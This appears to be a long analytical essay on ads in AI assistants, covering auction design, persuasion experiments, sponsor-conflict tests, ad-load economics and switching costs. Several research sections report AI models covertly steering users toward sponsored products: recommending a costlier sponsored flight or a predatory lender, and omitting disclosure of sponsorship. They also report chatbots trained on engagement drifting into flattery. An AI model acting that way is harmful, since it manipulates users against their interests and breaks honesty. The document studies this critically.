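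In Han and Dai's tests, the answers stayed closer to ad-free versions than answers from an earlier auction design did, but this protection depends on the settings. Halving λ raises the hotel's chance to 65%, and lowering the value of unpaid material from 0.6 to 0.5 lets the luggage maker in. Users would be unable to see either change, just as Google's advertisers couldn't see its pricing settings.

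Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, separate the ad auction from the writing of the answer. The assistant finishes its answer first, and advertisers then compete to put ready-made ads in the gaps between passages. They bid on broad subjects such as hotels or airlines, without seeing the conversation. If a gap is 70% likely to suit airline ads and 20% likely to suit hotel ads, its estimated value to an advertiser that bids $2 for airlines and 50 cents for hotels is $1.50. The company can check and label every ad in advance, and the ads don't change the answer's wording.

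Even so, people may not like ads in chatbot responses. Xu and colleagues surveyed 48 people about them in April 2025, and 64.6% called them unacceptable while 4.2% called them acceptable. More than a third of the written comments mentioned trust or objectivity. The sample is tiny, and people often object to ads that they later put up with. Such opinions also don't show whether people would tell an assistant less about themselves once it carried ads, which could matter more to a company that uses those conversations for targeting.

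### Training a model to sell

A company can also change an assistant's answers without an auction or any instruction to favour advertisers. Companies often train a model by having it write several answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The answers it learns to give therefore depend on what the score measures.

Suppose many users complain that their phone's battery runs down. The assistant could suggest a cheap replacement battery or compare new phones. If the score used to train the model includes purchases made through the assistant, the comparison will usually score higher, and the model will gradually learn to talk about new phones. This can happen without anyone mentioning an advertiser, and inspecting the model's instructions would reveal nothing wrong. Scoring by session length has a similar flaw, because an answer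 that solves the user's problem may end the conversation.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) show in *NaiAD* that a model can learn to sell from examples. They assembled 58,999 answers containing ads and trained a model on the best of them, which raised its scores for both usefulness and likely clicks. One of the four techniques they identified is to find the emotional need behind a question and present the product as relief. This was academic research, and most of the scores came from a model calibrated against human ratings, so the gain in clicks is a prediction.

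At least one company has tuned a chatbot for engagement. In 2023, Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters, reported that it had made conversations longer by using engagement data to choose among possible replies. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and partly blamed a training signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These cases show that companies train on user reactions and that the results can surprise them. They are not evidence that anyone trains an assistant to sell, because neither company's signal measured purchases or ad revenue.

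### What happens when a chatbot promotes products

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the largest shopping experiment here. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a prototype shop, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so on average they were no better or worse than the rest.

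| How the shop promoted the sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placed first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

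(The last column counts people who noticed no promotion as zero.)

Putting the sponsored books first (position, in the five degrees) made little difference, but what the chatbot wrote about them (framing) had a large effect. Telling the chatbot to hide its aim made it less persuasive, but people still bought many more sponsored books from it than from the search page, and few could identify what it had promoted.

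People also seemed content with their choices. When offered a dollar instead, those the chatbot had persuaded kept their book about as often as anyone else. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. A company that watched for returns or complaints would see little sign of a problem. But a free e-book is a low-stakes choice, and people may check more carefully before they buy a laptop or take out a loan.

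In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested ads in more ordinary conversations. Their prototype inferred each user's interests, picked a product and worked it into answers about things like meal plans and cover letters. The 179 participants saw no ads, unlabelled ads, or ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer. About half of those shown the link said they hadn't noticed it, and only three or four clicked on it. More of them asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop showing them.

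Participants rated the answers with unlabelled ads as more helpful and credible than those with no ads. Each group had only about 60 people, so this isn't good evidence that people prefer advertising, but it does suggest that satisfaction scores are a poor way to detect hidden ads. The prototype also did slightly worse on some standard tests. Its score on one set of general knowledge questions fell from 64.6% to 62.2%. According to AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), some participants said they had completely "outsourced" their decisions to the chatbot.

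*Monetizing the Conversation* (Zhuang, Chen and Wan, 2026) likewise found in two online experiments that ads didn't reduce satisfaction or trust. When the ads were part of the answer, people often didn't recognise them as ads but still remembered the brands.

### How much do labels help?

In Salvi and colleagues' shop, the labels and warning cut the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against labels, because the margin of error is wide enough to allow a real reduction of about 12 points. Even a reduction that large would leave most of the chatbot's influence intact.

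Research on disclosing other kinds of influence is also mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people were less persuaded by a chatbot about public policy when they knew beforehand that it was meant to persuade them. 79% of those who received the disclosure remembered it afterwards. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot. Warnings about the flattery slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot but had little effect on whether they took its advice. A label that people notice may therefore change their opinion of an assistant more than their behavior.

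Labels also affect where people want ads. In each of 258 conversations, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, put the same ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared the versions two at a time, with and without a "Sponsored" label, making 18,576 judgments. The scores for the four positions add up to one, so 0.25 is average. The table omits the early position, which was never the favourite.

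| | Before | Late in the answer | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference, no label | 0.132 | 0.352 | 0.281 |
| Overall preference, with label | 0.176 | 0.252 | 0.364 |

People preferred an unlabelled ad late in the answer, where it read naturally, but preferred a labelled ad after the answer, where they also said they would be most likely to click it. The examples were constructed and people only imagined clicking, but the results suggest that ChatGPT's present layout suits both users and advertisers, provided that OpenAI keeps labelling its ads.

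### Models with a conflict of interest

In *Ads in AI Chatbots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when a sponsor's interest conflicts with the user's. They set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants and told them the company would like them to favour certain airlines but did not order them to. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the alternative.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in about 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. The gap could reflect consideration for people with less money, but it also means richer users would get worse advice.

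In another test, the user asked to book a flight on a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative about 88% of the time. When models mentioned the sponsored option, they did not disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, so a check for factual errors would have missed the omission. GPT-5.1 also recommended a predatory lender in 71% of trials in which the lender was a sponsor.

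Wu and colleagues tested models under experimental instructions, not the assistants that companies sell, and a company that wanted a fairer booking agent could give it different instructions. Most models did favour the customer more when told to consider only the customer's interest. But with that instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. A company that tells its assistant to put the user first therefore also needs to test whether the instruction works.

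Users can protect themselves to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats these experiments on 12 models and finds that a short request from the user (about 30 tokens, or word fragments) removed the preference for sponsored products in all of them, except when the products were harmful. Seeing the options side by side doesn't solve that problem. Users also have to suspect a bias before they think of asking.

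All these experiments used prototypes, constructed text or models with special instructions. The evidence from a deployed product is OpenAI's report, less than two months after ads began, that they had no effect on its trust measures. OpenAI hasn't explained how it measures trust. Even a steady score couldn't confirm that ChatGPT's answers are independent, because users in the experiments were often happy with steered answers.

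### Why the separation might last

OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to keep its promise. If a scandal over paid answers drove away 1% of its 100 million subscribers, who bring in around $230 a year each, the company would lose about $230 million a year, more than a tenth of what its ads were bringing in before the holidays. Business customers might leave too. People use an assistant because they expect good advice, so advertisers also benefit from that trust.

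The history of search is also somewhat reassuring. Google found many other ways to earn more, and it still says that advertisers can't buy a place in the organic results.

Bias is also measurable, at least in principle. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference between how often an assistant recommends a product with and without a commercial intervention. Suppose an assistant normally names a brand in 30% of relevant answers, and payment raises that to 60%. An auditor would need about 40 answers with payment and 40 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. Staff could also expose a secret programme of paid recommendations, as documents in the Google trial exposed Google's pricing.

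### Why it might erode

A small bias would be much harder to detect. If payment raised the brand's share from 30% to 32%, the auditor would need about 8,400 answers of each kind to detect the change. Yet on a million shopping questions a day, that increase would produce 20,000 extra recommendations, which could be worth a lot to the advertiser.

An outside auditor also can't switch the payment off to see what changes. Comparing ChatGPT's free plan with its ad-free plans might help, but only if both use the same model and settings. And a model may favour a brand that has paid nothing. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tests skincare recommendations and finds that when products look identical, the well-known brand is recommended every time. Sellers can also rewrite their product descriptions to get more recommendations from a model without paying its maker. An auditor who finds that an assistant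 favours a brand therefore hasn't shown that the brand paid for it.

Users are in an even weaker position, because when they receive a single recommendation they can't see what the assistant left out. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something* (2026) also asks whether a party could pay to influence an answer about a political issue.

OpenAI could erode its promise without openly breaking it. It could suggest more follow-up questions that lead to shopping, or train its models on a measure of success that happens to rise with sales. Each change might look like an ordinary product improvement and pass a test of user satisfaction. OpenAI seems much less likely to sell rankings outright, because that would contradict a public promise and many employees would have to know about it. An agent that makes purchases is harder to judge, since the user may never see the other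 offers and OpenAI's promise refers only to answers.

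## Does competition keep ad load down?

Competition lowers ad load if people leave a service with many ads for a rival with fewer. Economists first worked out when to expect this in television and radio, which also give people something free and sell their attention to advertisers. The evidence that it happens in search is weak. Competition may limit ads more among assistants because several large ones carry none, but that could change quickly.

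### Ads as a price

Anderson and Coate (2005), in *Market Provision of Broadcasting*, model two television stations that compete for viewers, each of whom watches only one. The programmes are free, but every ad makes watching less pleasant, so a station that runs more ads is in effect charging more. An extra ad brings in money from everyone who keeps watching, though less than earlier ads did, because the keenest advertisers have already bought. It also sends some viewers to the other station. The station stops adding ads when these effects balance:

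*extra revenue per viewer = share of viewers lost × revenue per viewer*

The share of viewers lost plays the same role as *k* in the earlier formula for the most profitable ad load. A rival channel can raise that share, because people who would never give up television may still change the channel.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the price of an ad per viewer is 10 cents minus one cent for every ad the station runs. If the station runs three ads, each sells for 7 cents per viewer.

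| Viewers lost to the rival for each extra ad | Ads | Price per ad | Revenue per viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 cents | 25 cents |
| 10% | 3.8 | 6.2 cents | 24 cents |
| 20% | 2.9 | 7.1 cents | 21 cents |
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.4 cents | 14 cents |

A company that owned both stations would be in the first row, since a viewer who changed channel would still see its ads. Anderson and Coate cite analysts who saw something similar in American radio, where ownership became more concentrated after a 1996 law. New owners typically added one more ad break an hour, and the analysts described the owners' reasoning as "We own the other station they're most likely to change to".

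A second station doesn't always mean fewer ads, however. If there is only one station, viewers who barely enjoy it may stop watching as soon as the ads increase. A second station gives each viewer something closer to their taste, so an extra ad may drive fewer of them away.

In the table, competition for viewers makes ads scarcer and more expensive. Armstrong's *Competition in two-sided markets* (2005) models this situation, which he calls "competing bottlenecks". If each person uses only one service, advertisers can reach them only through that service, however many rivals it has. The services therefore compete for users but have little need to compete for advertisers. Each can keep its ad prices up by showing users fewer ads, as a monopolist would.

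### When people use several services

This power over advertisers weakens when people use several competing services, which economists call multi-homing. An advertiser that finds one service too expensive can reach the same person on another. Showing fewer ads then raises their price by less, so each service has a reason to show more.

Anderson and Coate test this by adding a second viewing period to their model. They compare a version where every viewer stays with the same station to one where every viewer switches stations between periods. If viewers hardly mind ads, the model gives a third more ads when everyone switches. The difference comes entirely from the advertisers' side, since viewers are equally tolerant of ads in both versions.

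Multi-homing can also weaken competition for users. *Either or Both Competition*, by Ambrus, Calvano and Reisinger, models people who can use one service, both or neither. Using one doesn't mean giving up the other, so the services don't take users from each other. In this model, the number of ads is the same whether one company owns both services or two companies own one each, and it is higher than would be best for everyone involved.

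So the number of companies in a market is a poor guide to its ad load. Ad load depends more on whether an extra ad makes people leave, and whether advertisers can reach them where they go.

### Google and Bing

In 2024 the United States District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had a monopoly in search. Google handled 89.2% of American queries in 2020, and nearly 95% of those on phones. Microsoft's Bing handled 5.5%. Relatively few people use more than one search engine, so search is close to the case where each user relies on a single service. If market share determined ad load, Google would have had a higher ad load than Bing.

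In the trial transcript from the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan says his impression is that Bing's ad load is higher than Google's. This is weak evidence, because he based it only on his own use and what colleagues had told him, and he was answering Google's own lawyer. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that 20–30% of Bing's queries are commercial and show ads. Google's figure is 20%, so Bing's ad frequency could be the same or up to 50% higher. Neither man said how many ads Bing puts on a page.

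If Bing does carry more ads than Google, that may be partly because it is worse at measuring the harm ads do, which Google's auction takes into account. Raghavan, who worked at Yahoo when it ran its own search engine, said Yahoo never managed to measure that harm as well as Google did. He recalled that around 2000, eBay bid on virtually every keyword, so a search for "Boeing 747" could return an ad offering to sell one.

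Bing also has far fewer searches to experiment on. Based on each search engine's share of American queries in 2020, Microsoft would have to use about 16% of Bing's searches to match an experiment on 1% of Google's. The founder of DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, testified that his company lacked the scale to experiment as much as it wanted. A company that can't measure a slow loss of users may well show too many ads, even if it wants to keep those users.

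Weaker demand from advertisers is a less convincing explanation. Advertisers testified that they spend no more than about 10% of their text ad budgets on Bing, so its ad slots attract less competition and each ad probably earns less. Microsoft would then need more ads to match Google's revenue per search, but in the simple formula, a lower price per ad doesn't by itself make extra ads profitable.

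Bing's users may also be less likely to leave than its small market share suggests. Bing handles about 80% of searches in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default. People who use Bing out of habit may put up with more ads than people who chose it.

A company with power over advertisers can profit from keeping ads scarce. Google raised its ad prices while keeping its limit of four text ads above the results, so its restraint doesn't show that monopoly is good for users.

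### How much does Google lose if search gets worse?

In 2020 Google tested the effect of making its search results worse. For about three months it degraded parts of its ranking system, lowering quality by one point on its internal scale. Removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower it by about half a point. The one-point drop was associated with a fall of only 0.66–0.99% in global search revenue.

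The court concluded that Google could make search significantly worse without losing significant revenue, and treated this as direct evidence of monopoly power. Google did not draw that conclusion, and Pandu Nayak, one of its search executives, warned that a much larger drop in quality might drive away many more people than the effect of a small drop suggested. The court also relied on Google's admission that, when it changes its search engine, it doesn't consider whether users will go to a specific rival. In the same statement, though, Google said that users it fails to satisfy will look elsewhere.

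Ryan Moulton, a Google engineer who has worked on search ranking for more than 18 years, objected to the court's reasoning in posts on X in May 2025. Search Engine Roundtable quotes him as saying the judge "thought these numbers were small instead of big". He said that people attempt fewer tasks when results are worse and more when they are better. He argued that the quality score and the measure of growth are both very noisy, so comparing them understates how much quality matters. He also thought it perverse to use experiments Google runs to improve search as evidence that it has no reason to improve it.

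Moulton said he had set up the experiments, but as a search engineer he never learned how they affected ad revenue. He was replying to an article about the case rather than to the court's opinion, and he didn't know exactly what the court had documented.

He is right that the loss is not trivial, since it would be about $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year on Google's 2021 ad revenue of $146 billion. Three months may also be too short to show the full effect, because Pandora's listeners took more than a year to react fully to extra ads. On the other hand, revenue may fall less than use, because people who get poor organic results may click on more ads. Still, a loss of around 1% is small for such a large drop in quality, and it fits the court's view that few users had an alternative they liked as much.

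Google changed the organic results in this test, not the ads, so the result can't give a value for *k*. But it suggests how weak the threat of users leaving can be. If extra ads annoyed people as much as that drop in quality did, but raised revenue by 5% before anyone left, Google would still gain much more revenue than it lost.

Rivals pushed Google to improve in ways that didn't involve ads. In 2017 Google found that Bing's first result arrived sooner 98% of the time, and it began a successful project to speed up its own results. It also hurried out its Bard chatbot, starting the public pilot one day before Microsoft announced a chatbot for Bing.

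### Search engines without ads

Neeva, a subscription search engine, shows how hard it is to compete by having no ads. Its co-founder, Sridhar Ramaswamy, had been a senior executive at Google, and by 2022 it answered about 60% of queries with its own technology. It closed the following year. Google blamed the subscription model, while Ramaswamy blamed Neeva's failure to become even an optional default in the main browsers. The court agreed that poor access to users contributed significantly. Neeva's failure is therefore not good evidence that people don't mind ads, since many never had a convenient chance to try it.

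Kagi, another subscription search engine without ads, has lasted longer. It had about 50,000 paying members in mid-2025. If each paid $10 a month, Kagi would take in $6 million a year, far too little to affect Google's business.

Anderson and Coate's model helps explain why such services stay small. In the model, a station that can charge viewers replaces an ad with a fee only if viewers would pay more to avoid the ad than the ad earns. An ad that earns 4 cents stays if a viewer would pay only 3 cents to avoid it. Counting both the fee and the remaining ads, viewers are worse off when stations charge than when stations rely on ads alone.

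People's stated preferences are also a poor guide to what makes them switch. In one Google survey, 74% of users wanted the company to keep their data for less than a year, but Google chose 18 months. DuckDuckGo, which competes on privacy, had 2.1% of American queries in 2020. Many people who say they dislike ads may likewise not switch.

### Which assistants have stayed free of ads?

An assistant's users don't have to pay to avoid ads, because several rivals offer free versions without them. In May 2026, Qiu and Mei found official descriptions of paid advertising for only three of the dozen assistants and AI search products they name: ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google's AI Overviews. The others included Google's Gemini app, Claude, Perplexity, Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. (A company might sell ads without publishing a description, so this is a count of announced advertising.)

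ChatGPT and Gemini have by far the largest audiences, but their user counts are hard to convert into market shares. OpenAI usually reports weekly users and Google monthly ones, and anyone who uses both assistants is counted twice, so shares based on these counts could add up to more than 100%. Google also puts AI answers in its search engine, where people may use them without thinking they are using an assistant.

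Multi-homing, or using several competing services, could limit ads on AI assistants more than it does in the broadcasting models, because people can choose an assistant for each question. Someone might keep using ChatGPT to edit letters but ask Gemini which dishwasher to buy. OpenAI would then lose the request that advertisers value most, even though that person would still count as a weekly user.

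Anthropic has made the clearest public refusal to run ads. In February 2026, days before OpenAI's test began, it promised to keep Claude free of ads and ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked ads in chatbots. Sam Altman called the commercials dishonest and replied that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people, while ads help pay for free access. He has a point about the business model, since Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and so gives up less by refusing ads than OpenAI would. Anthropic has also left itself room to change course, saying it would explain its reasons if it did.

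Unlike OpenAI, Perplexity moved away from ads. It began showing sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024, then phased its ads out, saying that users need to trust its answers. But Perplexity was small and its ads never became a large business, so it had little ad revenue to lose.

Google may restrain OpenAI's ad load more than either of them. Gemini is free, and Google can pay for it from a search business whose gross margins ran between 76% and 82% from 2014 to 2021. That puts Google in a much stronger position than Neeva, which needed subscribers from the start. But Google also has a reason to add ads to Gemini, because it loses a chance to sell an ad when someone asks Gemini for a dishwasher instead of searching for one. The more shopping questions move to Gemini, the more revenue Google gives up by keeping the app free of ads.

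Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit how many ads companies can show. Developers can use them to build ad-free assistants without permission from OpenAI or advertisers. But running a model costs money even if the model itself is free. Home users need suitable hardware, and a company that offers one to millions of people has to charge, show ads or lose money. Open-weight models are therefore likely to help skilled users and paying businesses more than the people who now see ads in ChatGPT.

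Rivals compete on having fewer ads, but only Anthropic has made this central to its marketing. Gemini is probably a bigger threat to OpenAI than Anthropic is, even though Google has never promised to keep Gemini free of ads.

### Have people left ChatGPT because of ads?

OpenAI's published results from its ad test cover trust and how often people dismiss ads, but not whether ads make people use ChatGPT less. Total user numbers don't show this either, since a service can lose users over ads and still grow. Claude's climb up the app charts in February 2026 is poor evidence that ads drove people away from ChatGPT, because it followed the Super Bowl commercials and came during a widely reported dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

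Ads have probably had little effect on ChatGPT use so far. The rough estimate from OpenAI's revenue was that the average user saw about one ad a week in August. If that user spends an hour a week with ChatGPT, the ad load is one ad an hour. If users are also as sensitive to ads as Pandora's listeners were, use would eventually fall by about 2%. Without a controlled experiment, a decline that small would be masked by the effects of new models, school holidays and publicity.

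OpenAI could measure how ads affect use by keeping a random group of free users without ads for a year or more, as Facebook does. Ads reached the United States, the United Kingdom and the rest of Europe months apart, so outside researchers with usage data could check whether use slowed in each place after the ads arrived. New models usually come out everywhere at about the same time, so their effects would largely cancel out. The comparison would still have to allow for the low ad frequency in the first weeks.

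### What if most assistants adopt ads?

We can use the invented figures from the television example to illustrate how much a rival's choice could matter. Suppose two equally good assistants start with half the users each, and 20% of one assistant's users switch to the other if it shows an extra ad. To earn the most revenue, the first company would do the following:

| What the second company does | Ads the first company shows | First company's share of users | Its revenue per 100 people in the market |
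|---|---|---|---|
| Shows no ads | 2.1 | 29% | $4.81 |
| Shows ads, and chooses its own number | 2.9 | 50% | $10.36 |
| Matches every change the first company makes | 5.0 | 50% | $12.50 |

A company with an ad-free rival still shows ads, but the rival makes them much less profitable. When the rival adopts ads too, the first company's revenue more than doubles, mostly because it gets its users back, and it shows about 40% more ads than before.

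Competition still limits ads at that point, because either company would lose users by adding more ads alone. It stops limiting them if each company expects the other to follow. Both can then raise their ad load without losing users to each other, and they end up showing as many ads as a single owner would. They don't need a secret agreement, because each can see the other's ads. This result assumes that nobody gives up assistants altogether, and a third company that stayed free of ads could prevent it.

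The most worrying development for users would be OpenAI and Google repeatedly raising their ad loads soon after each other. It would matter less if Google just once decided to put ads in Gemini, although this would remove the largest free alternative to ChatGPT that has no ads. The companies could not easily agree to show fewer ads. Anderson and Coate note that a 1981 ruling found that an American broadcasters' association had broken antitrust law by limiting ad minutes through an industry code.

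## How hard is it to leave an assistant?

Switching assistants is now fairly easy, and rivals offer tools to help. But changing search engines was easy too, and few people did it.

### Good terms first, worse terms later

A switching cost is what a user loses in time, data, habit or money by moving to a rival service. Paul Klemperer developed the standard two-stage model in the 1980s. In the first stage, users aren't tied to any company, so companies compete for them with low prices and introductory offers. In the second, users are tied in, and a company can treat them worse until leaving becomes worth the trouble. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys the theory that grew out of this model.

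Suppose a rival assistant is equally good and has no ads, and leaving costs a user 3 units of effort. The user stays as long as the ads cause less than 3 units of annoyance, so the company can impose up to 3. If a transfer tool cuts the cost of leaving to 1, the limit also falls to 1. It rises if the rival is worse or has ads of its own:

*most annoyance a user will accept = cost of leaving + quality advantage over the rival + annoyance of the rival's ads*

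If the user's current assistant is 2 units better and the rival's ads cause 1 unit of annoyance, the limit without the tool is 6.

Leaving an assistant is a one-time hassle, but its ads annoy the user every month. If leaving causes three units of annoyance, someone who expects to use the assistant for another 30 months should leave once its ads cause more than a tenth of a unit a month. Someone who thinks only about this month will put up with 30 times as much, or three units a month.

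A transfer tool may also protect only the people who know about it. Suppose ad revenue is proportional to annoyance. The company can cut its ads to 1 unit and keep everyone, or stay at 3 and lose the users who know about the tool. Staying at 3 earns more unless more than two thirds of users know about it. If the company sets ad load separately for each user, as Meta does, it can show fewer ads to the people most likely to leave and keep showing 3 units to everyone else.

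In theory, companies that expect to profit from locked-in users later should offer more to win them now. Farrell and Klemperer note that this competition can be even fiercer than ordinary competition. ChatGPT's free plan had no ads for more than three years, which looks a lot like an introductory offer, but people who join today get ads straight away.

A company that shows everyone the same ads may still limit them to attract new users, because ads that earn more from existing users also put off newcomers. OpenAI hopes to nearly triple its weekly users by 2030, so it has a reason to limit ads for now, but that reason will weaken as its growth slows.

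### What kept people on Google?

Google has paid some $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and phones, even though it has long argued that competition is "only a click away". Allcott, Castillo and colleagues ran a field experiment to find out why people stay with Google, reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026).

In spring 2024, researchers recruited Americans who used Chrome or Edge on a computer and had them install an extension that recorded their searches. The final sample was 1,461 people, 96% of whom mainly used Google. They randomly divided the Google users into groups.

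| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share during the paid period | Bing's share later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing that affected search | – | 1% |
| Active Choice | Asked people to choose a default and showed them how to set it | – | 2.5% |
| Switch Bonus | Paid $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | 60% | 22% |
| Default Change | Paid $10 to use Bing for two days, then left people alone | 73% | 40% |

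Asking people to choose a search engine made almost no difference, but getting them to try Bing had a large effect. A payment of just $1 raised Bing's share to 31% for two weeks. Of the people who switched for a payment and were then asked to choose, 33% kept Bing. Two thirds of those surveyed about why they stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

The Default Change group ended with the most people on Bing, partly because nobody prompted them to switch back. Of those still using it, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing.

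Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate what Bing's share of American desktop search would be under different conditions.

| Condition | Bing's share |
|---|---|
| As things are | 11% |
| Everyone pays attention and switching costs nothing | 11% |
| Everyone knows how good both search engines are | 20% |
| Both of the above | 24% |

Real preference therefore explains most of Google's lead, since Google would keep 76% of the market even in the last row. Unfamiliarity with Bing explains most of the rest. The estimated cost of changing the setting is negligible, but 34% of users never reconsider their default. Their inattention has little effect on Google's share because most inattentive Google users would choose Google anyway, and some inattentive Bing users would switch to Google.

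The experiment can't measure the effect of habit separately. People who liked Bing more after two weeks may have learned that it was good or simply got used to it, and 57% of those who chose to stay with it said they had got used to it. However, treating all of the change as habit leaves the estimated shares almost the same.

The experiment also tested whether ad load affects people's choice of search engine. For half of the people offered $10, the extension hid most of the ads on Bing. The estimated effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had expected this test to have limited statistical power, so the result doesn't prove that people don't care about ads. But it suggests that showing fewer ads may not help a rival much, even with people who have tried it.

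### What ties people to an assistant?

Someone who leaves a search engine gives up very little, but someone who leaves an assistant may lose years of conversations and everything the assistant has learned from them.

ChatGPT's memory is becoming more useful, but rivals have made it easier to move. *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a system in June that updates memories as time passes, with free users due to get it within weeks. To switch to Claude, users paste a prompt it supplies into their old assistant, then paste the resulting summary of what that assistant knows into Claude. Tom's Guide's *You can move your ChatGPT memory to Claude in 60 seconds* calls this surprisingly simple. Gemini has imported memories since March 2026, when Google's *Make the switch* (2026) promised that users could avoid "starting over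 from scratch".

But the summary leaves things out. Tech Policy Press's *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough* reports that ChatGPT's account of a user's personal life didn't fully match its list of saved memories, probably because it also searches old chats. The newsletter article *How I Switched from ChatGPT to Claude Without Losing Data* says most of its author's saved memories were outdated or irrelevant, and the accurate ones were a fraction of what ChatGPT had learned. A user who moves only the summary loses anything else the old assistant could have worked out from past conversations.

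Users can move past chats too. According to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), most major chatbots let people download their conversations, and Google and Meta accept chat files from other services. Users can upload a ZIP file of old chats and continue them in Gemini, according to Google's *ICYMI* (November 2026). Claude relies mainly on the memory summary. A Taiwanese guide, *換AI不用重教一次！Claude⇄ChatGPT雙向搬家* (蘇, 2026), covers moving memory, chats and skills (reusable instructions) in both directions between Claude and ChatGPT, with limits that depend on the user's plan, device and account.

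Choosing which chats to move is harder. Someone may want a new assistant to know about a job search but not a health scare. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, built a free tool called Selective Memory that flags sensitive conversations in an exported file so the user can remove them. It runs on the user's device but requires installing the programming language Python, which will put most people off.

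Connected accounts are more awkward to move. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) explain that since August, Plus and Pro subscribers have been able to set ChatGPT to act when an email arrives in Gmail or a message appears in Slack, a workplace chat service. ChatGPT can also do tasks on some websites where the user has signed in, and may stay signed in. Someone who leaves loses no content, since the emails stay in Gmail, but they have to grant permissions, sign in and write instructions again for each account. Users can share a scheduled task with another ChatGPT user, who gets a separate copy and connects their own apps. There seems to be no equivalent for sharing one with someone who uses Claude or Gemini.

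Personal agents could be harder to leave. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and Meta's Muse is a competing product. After a year of use, such an agent may have information about which emails matter, which shops its user trusts and which decisions need approval. Some of that would fit in a written summary, but much of it might not, and neither company appears to have announced a way to move an agent's whole setup to a rival.

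Agents could also make leaving easier. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that they can take over any part of a move that has a clear test of success, such as whether the data arrived. The remaining obstacles would be context that the user can't export and cases where other people would have to move too. A rival's agent could reconnect a new user's accounts in an evening, but the company the user is leaving has little reason to build an agent that does this well.

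The advantage of being a phone's default assistant doesn't depend on data. People can install another assistant's app, but they may lose the dedicated button or voice command, and the new app may have less access to the rest of the phone. In search, defaults had a large effect because they determined which engines people tried. Allcott and colleagues estimate that making Bing the default on all browsers would raise its share by 39 percentage points but leave many people with a search engine they like less, at an average cost equivalent to $73 per user a year.

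### Evidence that people can leave

Many people left ChatGPT in early 2026, or at least tried something else. *How I Switched from ChatGPT to Claude Without Losing Data* reports that ChatGPT uninstalls rose 295% in a single day. It also reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude's free users had grown by over 60% since January and daily sign-ups had quadrupled. Tom's Guide's *Google just fixed the biggest problem with leaving ChatGPT* links the departures to a campaign called QuitChatGPT. The uninstall figure comes without a baseline, and some of those people may have come back. Still, the episode shows that many people can switch quickly when they have a reason.

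The best evidence is *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), which surveyed 1,999 American assistant users in June 2026. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43% used different assistants for different tasks. In the month before the survey, 77% had used Gemini, the largest ad-free alternative to ChatGPT. Unfamiliarity with competitors therefore protects ChatGPT much less than it protected Google.

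Even so, a few months after the switching wave, ChatGPT was still the main assistant for 58% of them, and Claude for only 7%. Some users may also underrate assistants they haven't tried. Zou found that 76% of Claude's users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. This resembles what happened with Bing, though people who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to start using it.

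Zou also had people choose between hypothetical plans, and their choices implied that avoiding sponsored content in answers was worth $6.46 a month. If moving to another assistant is a nuisance worth $20, someone who really valued ad-free answers that much would recover the cost in just over three months. That is probably too optimistic, because the choices were hypothetical and the question was about sponsored answers, which sound worse than a labelled ad underneath. (Zou works at Profound, which sells companies tools for tracking how they appear in AI answers.)

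Switching is also easier for people who know how. Shanklin (2026), in *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*, calls the process simple but warns that readers have to know where to look.

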